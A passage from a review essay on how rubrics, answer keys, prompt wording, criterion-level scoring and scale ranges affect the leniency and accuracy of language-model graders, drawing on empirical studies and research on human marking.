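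The point scheme raised QWK considerably for two of these models in public law, even when they already had the solution, but added little or nothing in criminal law. GPT-5.1 did worse with every addition, and nobody has explained why. The sample of sixteen scripts is small, and QWK doesn't measure whether the errors were lenient or severe.

In one small study in Nagl's review, a model grader inflated scores by a wide margin. Researchers had language models sit the Polish exam for a public procurement appeals board, which requires candidates to draft a judgment. The official committee failed three of the model-written judgments for fundamental errors and gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model grader that had both the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. A likely reason is that a rubric that adds up points for separate items doesn't easily account for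 an error that should fail the whole script. The review notes that writers on German law exams want each grading sheet to define such errors in advance, but nobody tested whether that would have made the model grader fail these three judgments.

### Longer instructions in a pass/fail task

The pass/fail experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff shows more clearly what extra instructions do when every grader has the answer key. Ten models judged whether each of 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields, was correct. Each model graded with three lengths of prompt and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 grader designs. Each prompt length therefore produced 12,000 verdicts. False passes fell from 81.3% to 52.4% of errors, but the fall looks much less impressive in approximate counts.

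| Prompt | Wrong verdicts | False passes | False fails | False passes minus false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 406 | 330 | 76 | 254 |
| Medium | 386 | 283 | 103 | 180 |
| Longest | 475 | 249 | 226 | 23 |

An average grader marking 600 answers would give about 16 false passes and 4 false fails with the shortest prompt, and about 12 false passes and 11 false fails with the longest. The longest prompt nearly removed the inflation of the pass rate, but mostly by failing more correct answers. In total, it prevented 81 false passes and added 150 false fails, and overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 96.0%.

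With the longer prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed more good answers, but neither passed fewer bad ones. Together they produced about two thirds of the additional false fails. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b became stricter in a more useful way. Its false passes fell from 16 to 4, although its false fails rose from 9 to 25.

Some of the false fails may be correct. The longest prompt produced 226 of them, and about 139 were on answers whose "correct" verdict was the one that at least 90% of the designs had reached. A strict grader that noticed a real flaw the others missed would therefore have been counted as wrong.

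The change also cannot be attributed to length or detail alone, because the longest prompt included 14 worked examples, a step-by-step procedure and explicit rules for strictness. One rule was to fail a multi-part answer if any part was wrong or missing. Another was to check the reasoning as well as the final result, so a grader following it could fail an answer whose final result matched the key. Separating the effects of these additions would require adding them one at a time.

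### One sentence can move the whole scale

Habibullah and colleagues isolated single sentences and found far larger effects than the whole long prompt had. Their normal prompt described the grader as strict but fair. A harsher version of that description told the grader, in three sentences, that it was a harsh teaching assistant, that it should give flawed work the minimum defensible score, and that it should give no partial credit for code that did not run correctly. The rest of the prompt, including the rubric and the reference solution, stayed the same.

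On the computer vision exam, this change raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points out of 35. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave all or nearly all students zero. Larger models did not reliably do better. The commercial models graded more harshly but did not give nearly everyone zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

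Replacing the word "harsh" with "rigorous" or "fair", while keeping the other two sentences, changed the error by only one or two points. The sentence against partial credit alone made two of the three models tested stop grading. It also contradicted the rubric, which awarded points for parts of a solution. An instructor could easily write such a sentence without noticing the conflict.

The same harsh wording improved seven of the 17 open models on the machine learning exam, which 1,038 students took and which was worth about 65 points. Fifteen of the 17 had graded that exam too generously with the normal prompt, and the harsh wording offset some of the excess. Lenient wording helped GPT-5.4 on one exam and hurt it on the other. On the first exam, where GPT-5.4 had been 4.45 points too harsh, lenient wording cut its average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second, it raised the error from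 4.30 to 8.30 and left scores almost eight points too high. Such wording moves scores up or down without making the grader better at telling good work from bad, so whether it helps depends on whether the grader was too harsh or too generous to begin with.

Less obvious features of the wording may also be linked to the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model grader would pass an answer, from the text of the criterion alone. Most of the criteria came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The classifier did better than chance, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8 even after the researchers corrected for the imbalance between passes and fails.

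This alone doesn't show a bias, because some criteria are harder to meet. Most answers may fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose, and a classifier can learn that. So Bagaria and colleagues ran two experiments in which the correct verdict should flip. When they paired an answer meant to satisfy a criterion with one meant to violate it, the grader's verdicts changed as expected in only 38% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer but reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict flipped in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's.

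A grader like that is barely using the criterion. But the grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model had written the altered answers and criteria, so some of the pairs may not have been true opposites. The results also don't show whether the grader tended to pass both versions or fail both, and only passing both would inflate scores. Lin's newer graders, which gave empty sheets zero and official answers nearly full marks, clearly responded to the work they were grading.

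### Essays, where there is no key

Graders of composition tasks have only the rubric text to guide them. In Lin's experiment, the rubric made no visible difference. The six writers' essay scores differed from one another by at most 4% of full marks, whether the graders had a rubric with as many as 26 levels or no rubric.

On the questions for which the examiners had published no criteria, mostly free writing, the intraclass correlation between graders was only 0.466, against more than 0.94 on the questions with detailed rubrics. The gap between the highest and lowest grader on the same answer was about the same for both groups, at 8% to 9% of full marks. The correlation was lower on the questions without criteria because the answers' average scores hardly differed, so differences between graders made up more of the variation in scores.

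The six competent models may have written essays of similar quality, or the graders may be unable to tell good prose from very good prose. Lin could not decide between these explanations without human marks. Sunkavalli's model graders distinguished between school essays to some extent, but those essays varied far more in quality.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models with two kinds of prompt, using nearly 40,000 essays with human scores. The short prompt contained only the scale and, for analytic scoring, the names of the criteria. The long prompt contained the full rubric, with a description of each level. The table gives the average gap between the model and human scores, first for the short prompt and then for the full rubric.

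| Model grader | School essays, one overall score (1–6) | Learners' essays, three criteria (1–5) | Learners' essays, six criteria (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 → −0.05 | −0.19 → −0.34 | −0.66 → −0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 → −0.34 | −0.39 → −0.60 | −1.06 → −1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 → −0.44 | −0.64 → −0.85 | −1.04 → −1.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.47 → −0.68 | −1.33 → −1.49 | −1.57 → −1.49 |
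| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.45 → −1.11 | −1.11 → −1.29 | −1.39 → −1.27 |

All five models graded too severely on every collection. In holistic scoring, the full rubric brought all of them closer to the human average, as one would expect if clearer standards make a severe grader less severe. When the models scored three separate criteria, the full rubric moved all five further from the human average. When they scored six, it made two models more severe and three slightly less severe.

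Compression followed a similar pattern. When Llama 70B gave one overall score, the full rubric widened the standard deviation of its scores from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human scores' 1.01, and exact matches rose from 17% to 47%. For grammar in the six-criteria collection, the full rubric narrowed the standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.37, further from the human scores' 0.69. The average gap for grammar still shrank slightly, from −1.04 to −0.95, so checking only the average would make the full rubric look like an improvement.

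Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long list of descriptions for several criteria demands too much of the model at once. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in their writers and rubrics. The essays with separate criteria came from people learning English. Human raters make allowances for learners, as Kucia and colleagues point out, but a model may apply a description of excellent grammar literally. Scoring the same essays both ways, with the same amount of rubric text, would help distinguish these explanations.

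A more detailed rubric can also inflate essay scores. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four 2024 models score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test with the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or only a 0-to-5 scale. As the rubric became more detailed, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores and agreed less with the experts. The other three models did not show this pattern. They agreed with the experts more with a rubric than without one, but the full rubric was hardly better than the summary. The difference in QWK was less than 0.01 for two of these models and not significant for the third.

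Shortening a rubric seems to do little harm as long as it still describes the specific task. Yoshida's summary kept the description of what an essay needed for each score, but when *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced the detailed rubric for one ASAP essay task with a generic one that could apply to almost any task, QWK fell from 0.638 to 0.561.

### Rubrics written by models

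A good rubric takes time to write. Nagl cites a set of legal exercises for which each item, with its rubric, took about three hours of expert work. Language models can write criteria instead, and the results look sensible. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five models to write criteria for judging chatbot replies and summaries. The models typically proposed five to seven criteria for each kind of text. For chatbot replies, most of these matched criteria that people had already defined for the same data. For summaries of biomedical papers, the match was less reliable, and with some models only a third to a half of the criteria had a human counterpart.

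The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently, but a consistent grader can still inflate scores. When Siro and colleagues added scored sample outputs to the prompt, the new scores usually correlated well with the old ones. Different models agreed less with each other, and all of them were less reliable on criteria about facts.

In the studies that Nagl reviews, rubrics written by models also tend to produce lower agreement than those written by experts, and in one study agreement fell when a model elaborated on a human rubric. These comparisons measure only agreement, so it remains unclear whether model-written rubrics raise or lower scores. One could test this by grading the same scripts with an expert's rubric and a model's, then comparing both average scores with human marks.

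A sample solution written by a model may matter much less than an official answer. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) trained small models to score short answers using a rubric and a model-written sample solution. Removing the solution lowered the accuracy measure by an average of only 0.1 points out of 100. These scorers had learned from scored answers and still had the rubric, so the result doesn't contradict Lin's, but it shows that a sample solution can be redundant when the grader has other information about what a correct answer looks like.

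Lin's rubrics fall between the two kinds because a model wrote them from standards that examiners had already published. Humans had decided what a good answer contains, and copying that out accurately is easier than deciding it.

### What rubrics do for human examiners

*The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), a review by Jonsson and Svingby, concluded that rubrics make human marking more consistent, especially when they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by examples or rater training. This agrees with the finding that task-specific content helps model graders. But some of the benefit in schools and universities may come from the examples and training that accompany the rubric. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt similarly mixed rules with examples.

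The legal studies in Nagl's review measured how much markers' grades differ. In one, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another, the spread of grades was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

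These human markers agreed clearly better when they had criteria with points attached than when they had only a model solution. Lin's model graders agreed just as well without the criteria. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Without criteria, someone marking a long legal opinion has to decide how much each step is worth, whereas many of Lin's questions required short answers with few points to distribute. Lin also used just two models at different settings, so the graders were much more alike than a panel of human markers.

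Human raters who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret its criteria differently. Most of this research measures agreement between raters, which a rubric can improve without making their scores less generous.

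## Scoring each criterion separately

Scoring each criterion separately can make grades more or less generous, depending on which criteria are included, how often the grader misjudges them, and how its verdicts are combined into a total.

### From criteria to a total

Analytic scoring divides the quality of the work into criteria, scores each one, and takes the weighted sum as the total. Many rubrics for model graders use yes/no criteria. For *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), experts wrote such criteria for 528 reasoning problems, with a median of six per problem. A grader had to be able to check each criterion without seeing the reference answer, so "calculates the length of side AB" was too vague unless it gave the length. The criteria also had to cover the whole ideal answer without overlapping. If two criteria overlap, the same mistake loses marks twice.

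Scoring each criterion separately could reduce inflation because the grader has to consider each fault. Someone who gives an essay a single mark may let missing evidence pass because the prose is good, but a criterion such as "gives a source for the main claim" requires a yes or no answer. A favourable impression also inflates the total less if it affects only one criterion's score at a time. This benefit disappears if the impression raises all the scores together, which is known as the halo effect.

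But scoring criteria separately can also inflate scores, even when every verdict is correct. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and nearly everyone meets four of them, such as including a title and keeping to the word limit. A student who meets those four and only two of the six harder ones gets 60%. Faults that no criterion covers don't lower the score, so an essay with all ten features and an absurd conclusion gets full marks. Wrong verdicts add further error, and a rubric with many small criteria creates many chances for them.

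### How wrong verdicts change the total

Let $s$ be the share of the criteria that the work truly meets. The grader credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$, the false-credit rate, and refuses credit for a met one with probability $b$, the false-denial rate. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the average leniency that had the same letter earlier.) The met criteria make up a share $s$ of the total, and the grader credits a fraction $1-b$ of them. The unmet criteria make up $1-s$, and the grader credits a fraction $a$. With equal weights, the expected total is therefore

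$$E = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

The table shows the result for a grader with a false-credit rate of 0.20 and a false-denial rate of 0.05.

| True share met | Credit for met criteria | Credit for unmet criteria | Expected total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.350 | +0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.100 | 0.575 | +0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.020 | 0.875 | −0.025 |

The same grader inflates weak work and slightly underrates strong work, because weak work has many unmet criteria that the grader can credit by mistake. In the equivalent formula $a + s(1-a-b)$, the factor $1-a-b$, here 0.75, is the compression slope, and a paper that meets none of the criteria still gets 20%. The errors balance when $s = a/(a+b)$, or 0.8 in this example. A class whose papers meet 80% of the criteria on average would show no inflation in its average score, even though its weakest papers gained marks.

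The formula for the trivia graders' pass rate, given in the discussion of which graders inflate scores, is the same equation applied to whole answers instead of criteria. For whole answers, Llama 3 70B had a false-credit rate of about 0.12 and a false-denial rate of about 0.01.

Because the number of criteria does not appear in the formula, splitting a rubric more finely leaves the expected inflation unchanged as a share of the total, as long as the two error rates stay the same. It does make the inflation more predictable, since averaging over more verdicts reduces the random error but not the bias. If errors on different criteria are independent, the total for a half-correct paper has a standard deviation of about 0.14 with 5 criteria and 0.05 with 50. A gain of 0.075 is therefore hard to distinguish from luck with 5 criteria, while with 50 most half-correct papers gain something.

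Splitting criteria more finely may also change the error rates. A narrow criterion with a definite answer should be easier to judge than a broad one, but a vague criterion such as "shows some awareness of context" is easy to credit whatever the work contains. Weights matter when error rates differ between criteria, since false credit on a three-point criterion inflates the total score three times as much as on a one-point criterion.

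Real graders can differ considerably in these rates. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for grading with rubrics and test it on reports by three AI research systems. Experts had written 931 yes/no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3, for 65 questions about AI research. Two models graded the same reports, and the table shows the average share of the weighted criteria each credited.

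| System that wrote the reports | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The two graders rank the systems in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash gives every system a higher score than Sonnet 4.5 does. There are no human scores for these verdicts, so nobody knows which grader is more accurate. The gap varies from 0.04 for Grok3's reports to 0.15 for OpenAI's. Sonnet 4.5 scored these two systems almost the same, so the gaps should be similar if each grader had fixed error rates. With only 65 questions, some of the difference may be chance, but the error rates probably depend on the work being graded as well as on the grader. Values of $a$ and $b$ measured on one set of papers may therefore not hold for another.

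Patel and colleagues report that when five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, graded answers to the GIM problems, their average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. Sunkavalli's graders of English essays differed by much more, 15% to 33% of the score range. Splitting rubrics into atomic criteria may have narrowed the gap between graders, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and 292 of the 820 GIM problems had a single exact answer instead of a rubric.

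### Penalties, doubts and required criteria

Simple addition lets strengths make up for any weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch soften this by allowing negative weights for faults. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, their total is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

and the program moves any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 1 down to 1. Suppose three merits have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a dangerous factual error has a weight of −4. An answer with all three merits and the error gets (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault the grader finds.

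A grader that answers "yes" too often inflates scores on criteria that award points but lowers them on criteria that deduct points, such as "contains a factual error". A grader that tends to overlook things has the opposite effect, because it misses both merits and faults. Correcting for leniency therefore requires separate error rates for the two kinds of criteria.

The treatment of uncertainty can also change the total score. Autorubric lets a grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and in their benchmark runs, Rao and Callison-Burch dropped such criteria from the calculation. If a paper meets six of ten criteria but is too vague for the grader to judge two of the others, its score becomes 6/8, or 75%, and the writer gains 15 percentage points by being vague. Counting an abstention as zero avoids this but penalises writers for the grader's limits. The software offers both options,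 and a rubric's author has to choose one.

GIM uses a rule with the opposite tilt. The grader gives each criterion a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and states its confidence $c_i$, also between 0 and 1. The total for $n$ criteria is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i c_i$$

Because the sum is divided by the number of criteria instead of by the total confidence, doubt can only lower the score. An answer that meets all six criteria gets 0.9 if the grader is 90% confident in each verdict, while an unmet criterion contributes zero however unsure the grader is. A less confident grader therefore looks harsher than a more confident one that reaches the same verdicts.

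Some faults should not be offset by good marks on other criteria. Suppose a medical student examines a patient while an examiner marks a ten-item checklist, and the student does everything on it except ask about drug allergies before prescribing. Adding up the items gives the student 90%. An alternative is to make the allergy question a required criterion that caps the total at 50% if the student misses it. The next table applies both rules, with the same false-credit rate of 0.20 and false-denial rate of 0.05 as before.

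| Student | Correct total, addition | Expected total, addition | Correct total, cap | Expected total, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the allergy question | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Misses nothing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The cap brings the dangerous performance much closer to a fail, but it also makes the score depend more on a single verdict. In four cases out of five, the grader notices the omission and the student gets 50%. In the fifth, the grader wrongly credits the question and the student gets about 95%. A flawless student has a 5% chance of being capped by mistake, which rises to 23% with five required criteria because one false denial is enough. Caps therefore work best for a few requirements that a grader can check reliably, and it makes sense for a person to confirm each cap before a student fails because of it.

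A model grader gave high scores to Polish appeals-board judgments that the official committee had failed. A cap could have lowered those scores, but only if the rubric had named the fatal errors and the grader had recognised them.

### One call for all criteria, or one for each

A model grader can score all the criteria in one response or score each one in a separate call. Separate calls take more compute because the model has to process the same work each time, but they prevent earlier scores from influencing later ones.

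Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays. In the main experiment, the models scored all five competencies in one call. The six cheapest models then scored each competency in its own call, for 3,750 calls in all. The median halo, measured by residual correlations, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned analysis, so it is exploratory, but the effect is large and the essays were the same in both conditions.

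Trained human raters show halo too. Sunkavalli fitted the Rasch model to human and language model scores together on two of the English tasks. The median language model had a halo of 0.19 on one task and 0.37 on the other, and no language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either task. The planned comparison, which used different essays for humans and language models, had suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

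Reducing the halo effect may not change the average score, because the effect raises some scores and lowers others. The benefit is greater for required criteria, because the halo effect can keep a fluent answer that omits a required fact from having its score capped.

Other criteria can affect a verdict even without a general impression. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term *rubric interference* for changes in a verdict that depend on which other criteria the model grades at the same time. The researchers had open models judge medical conversations from HealthBench on each criterion alone, then on up to ten criteria together. Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of the conversations kept every verdict. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same prompt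 agreed at least 98% of the time.

Interference between criteria grows with the length of the list. On a set of scientific answers scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points when it graded two criteria together and 0.36 points when it graded eight. When the researchers added irrelevant criteria from unrelated conversations, only 20% of the answers kept all their scores.

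These changes go in either direction, so they aren't evidence of inflation. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded a fill-in-the-blank answer about business ethics. Grading the criteria together raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered the factual support score from 3 to 2, so their sum stayed the same. A total can therefore hide a good deal of interference, which would still affect feedback based on the separate scores or a cap on one of them.

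It is also unclear whether judging criteria separately produces better verdicts. The researchers compared both kinds of verdict with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Qwen3-32B matched GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but the much smaller Qwen3-8B matched it more often when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%). GPT-4.1 can itself be wrong about medicine, but the pattern fits a possibility the researchers raise, that related criteria sometimes provide useful context.

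One remedy is to train a model to give the same scores when it grades several criteria together, which takes less compute, as when it grades each one separately. For Qwen3-8B, this training raised the share of scientific answers whose scores all matched from 22% to 59%. It would not correct a model that is too generous when grading criteria separately, because those scores are the training target.

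The order in which criteria are listed can also affect scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, from 1 to 5 and without written reasons. They rotated the list so that each criterion appeared in every position equally often. They ran one test for each combination of model and criterion, and in 58 of the 60, the average score depended significantly on the criterion's position.

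Xu and colleagues compared each criterion's average score in its most favourable position with its average in the least favourable. The gap averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the model and the collection. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on one criterion for the summaries. Always listing the criteria in the same order builds such a shift into every score. These shifts may partly cancel in the total, because moving one criterion into a favourable position moves another out of it.

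Averaging over several orders brought the scores more closely into line with human ratings in six of the twelve combinations of model and collection, compared with repeating one fixed order equally often. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The measure was correlation, so the effect on leniency is unknown. Separate calls avoid the problem altogether, since a list of one has no order. (The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores is a different matter.)

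Scoring each criterion in a separate call does not remove a grader's general leniency. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria, one call per criterion. Its total scores averaged 0.17 too high on a 0-to-1 scale, although they ranked the conversations well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. On the reply-length criterion, it recognised 70% of the brief replies but only 14% of the verbose ones. The conversations and their reference labels were synthetic, and a second annotation of half the conversations agreed only moderately well with the labels, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain. Splitting the criteria also did not correct severity in the models that Kucia and colleagues tested, which graded too harshly in both formats.

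### What happens when people split their marks

Research on human marking offers more direct evidence on average scores. *A comparison of holistic, analytic, and part marking models in speaking assessment* used an online English test with four tasks, from simple interview questions to a one-minute monologue. Examiners marked recordings in three ways, using the European framework for language ability, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). Holistic marking gave one level for the whole test, part marking gave one for each task, and analytic marking gave four for the whole test, one each for coherence, language, pronunciation and hesitation. The level descriptions were the same throughout, so only the way of splitting the marking changed.

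Four examiners marked 240 tests both holistically and by part. On the six-level scale, holistic marks averaged 3.70 and part marks 3.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later round, ten examiners marked 400 tests both analytically and by part. Analytic marks averaged 3.54 and part marks 3.31, and this difference was significant. When the researchers analysed all three methods together, analytic marking was the most lenient and part marking the most severe, with half a level between them.

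The averages were similar, but about 31% of candidates in the first round and about 48% in the second received a neighbouring level when the method changed. The correlations between methods were still high, at 0.88 and 0.80.

The examiners' comments help explain the direction of the score differences. One examiner said that he paid less attention to a poor performance on a single task when he marked holistically. Part marking made each weak answer count, as expected if splitting forces a grader to face faults. Analytic marking had no criterion for whether the answer addressed the task, so a fluent, well-pronounced answer that missed the point could still score well. One examiner admitted taking irrelevance into account anyway, "almost instinctively". Splitting by task and splitting by linguistic feature therefore pushed scores in opposite directions, even though both used four separate marks.

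The study is a limited test of inflation. It had no agreed benchmark scores, so analytic marking may have been too lenient, part marking too severe, or both. Almost no candidate received both a holistic and an analytic mark, so comparing those two methods depends on using part marking to link the two rounds. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies of essay marking, whose findings conflict. Barkaoui found in 2011 that raters were more lenient with analytic marking, while Wiseman found in 2012 that they were more severe.

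*A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, a Chinese study by Lin and Xiao, found practically no difference in average scores between the two methods. Fifteen raters marked 300 university placement essays holistically, then marked them again after a five-day break on five criteria taken from the same scale. The choice of method explained none of the variance in the scores. The raters also agreed about equally well with both methods, with a reliability of 0.80 for a single holistic mark and 0.82 for a single analytic one.

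However, the variance figures in their data imply that an essay's holistic and analytic scores correlate at only about 0.2, although the raters agreed well with one another under each method. Such a low correlation is hard to believe when the same people apply the same criteria to the same essays. An error in matching the two sets of records would produce this pattern, but that is a guess. Such an error would not affect the comparison of averages, which doesn't depend on the matching.

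Several other studies measured agreement or reliability instead of average scores. In Park and Yan's *An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale* (2019), nine certified raters of an American university's English placement test marked 152 essays on a holistic scale and agreed rather poorly. Park and Yan then turned the scale into a list of yes/no criteria. The raters used the list on 200 essays and both the list and the holistic scale on another 100, and their agreement and consistency improved greatly. The yes/no questions also reduced the mental effort of applying the holistic scale.

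In *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, Schipolowski and Böhme (2016) compared 14 yes/no criteria with holistic scales on texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders and found the holistic scales more reliable than most of the single criteria. This may still be compatible with the previous study, because a total of 14 unreliable judgments can be more reliable than any one of them. The lower reliability of single criteria matters mainly for rubrics in which one criterion can cap the total. Schipolowski and Böhme also found that content and structure were closely related under both methods, while correct language was clearly distinct, so correlated criteria don't necessarily indicate a halo effect.

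In a much smaller study, *Investigation of Rater Tendencies and Reliability in Different Assessment Methods*, Koçak (2020) had 12 mathematics teachers mark six students' solutions, first by general impression, then on four criteria with scores from 1 to 3, and finally on the same criteria with descriptions of each level. An index of how much the teachers differed in severity fell from 7.2 for general impressions to 4.9 for the plain criteria, then rose to 6.5 with the descriptions. All the teachers used the methods in the same order on the same six solutions, so practice may have contributed to these changes.

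Scoring each criterion separately often makes human raters more consistent, but it can make them either more or less generous. The speaking test suggests that the direction depends on which criteria are chosen. No experiment of comparable design has settled the question for model graders.

### When the total contradicts the overall judgement

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the education researcher D. Royce Sadler raised the more basic objection that lists of criteria do not capture the full complexity of judging quality and can distort grades. He identified six anomalies in the way assessors use them. He concluded that explicit grading schemes have a weaker theoretical basis than most people assume, and that overall judgement is worth reconsidering.

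Suppose one history essay covers every required cause of a war, cites its sources and has a clear structure, but never explains how the causes fit together. Another omits one cause but offers an original and convincing explanation. An experienced reader might clearly prefer the second essay, even though the first has the higher total. This can happen even when every criterion is scored correctly, because the second essay's best quality may be missing from the list or may depend on a relation between criteria that adding the scores doesn't capture.

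The objection is strongest for open-ended tasks. *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, a University of British Columbia blog post summarising a related chapter by Sadler, explains that his criticism concerns "divergent" work, for which very different responses can be equally good. Essays, legal opinions and research proposals are divergent in this sense. Calculations with one right answer are not, and neither are most of the exam questions on which an answer key helped model graders so much.

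Defenders of rubrics reply that the critics have little data. Panadero and Jonsson's *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (2020) found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and that some had a narrow idea of what a rubric is. It recommends testing each alleged weakness empirically. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* reports that this review found little empirical support for any of five main criticisms, including one about the limits of criteria and analytic assessment. It adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback instead of final grades.

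That last reply doesn't help here, because score inflation is a problem of final grades. It is fair to ask for evidence, and some now supports a limited version of Sadler's claim. The examiner who marked down irrelevant answers without a criterion for relevance was using experience to correct an incomplete list. The model grader's high totals for the failed Polish judgments are a stronger example. Neither case shows that overall scores are more accurate in general. A total of separate criterion scores at least records where the marks came from, so a reader can trace an error in it, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

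The total of the criterion scores and a separate overall score can also be used to check each other. When they disagree, Sadler would presumably trust the experienced reader's overall score, but that reader may have been swayed by good prose or missed an error that the criteria caught. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a reason to read the work again. If the second reading shows that the overall score was right, the criteria or their weights need correcting.

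## Scale length, level descriptors and the order of scores

A score of 4 means little until the grader knows the scale's range and what separates a 4 from a 3. A rubric provides part of that meaning through its range and its level descriptors, which state what work must show to earn each score. The rest comes from the grader's habits. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five language models graded the same answers with an ordinary 1-to-5 rubric. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of them, while Mistral Small gave 4 more often than human graders did.

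### The same judgement on three scales

Suppose a grader thinks an essay lies exactly halfway between the worst and best work the scale allows. The essay's score is then 2.5 on a 0–5 scale, 3 on a 1–5 scale and 5.5 on a 1–10 scale. If a program divides that score by the maximum, the essay gets 50%, 60% or 55%, respectively.

| Position between worst and best | 0–5 scale | 1–5 scale | 1–10 scale |
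|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0 = 0% | 1 = 20% | 1 = 10% |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.25 = 25% | 2 = 40% | 3.25 = 32.5% |
| Halfway | 2.5 = 50% | 3 = 60% | 5.5 = 55% |
| Best possible | 5 = 100% | 5 = 100% | 10 = 100% |

If $q$ is the position on the scale, from 0 to 1, $m$ the lowest score and $M$ the highest, the percentage comes to

$$q + (1-q)\frac{m}{M}$$

Dividing a score by the highest possible score inflates the resulting percentage when the scale starts above zero, and weak work gains the most. On a 1–5 scale with a pass mark of 50%, an essay passes with 2.5, which is only three eighths of the way from 1 to 5. Using $(S-m)/(M-m)$ instead, where $S$ is the score and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, removes this inflation.

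Allowing only whole-number scores can also inflate grades, though by a smaller amount. The 0–5 scale has six levels and no middle one, so an essay that deserves 50% must get 2 or 3, which is 40% or 60%. A grader who always rounds up adds ten percentage points to the score of each such essay.

Ordinary code can correct the conversion. It can't correct a grader who judges differently because the range is different.

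### Which range agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how a scale's range affects scoring by people and models. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The items came from six collections and covered tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a remark is or how good a summary is. The students used each scale in a separate round, about a week apart, and both students and models could give fractional scores. Most of the prompts named factors to consider but did not describe the levels, so graders had to rely on habit to decide what each number meant.

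The second and third columns of the table compare the average human score with the average model score. The other columns give the reliability of each group's average.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Average gap (% of range) | Reliability, six men | Reliability, six women | Reliability, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.950 |
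| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.947 |

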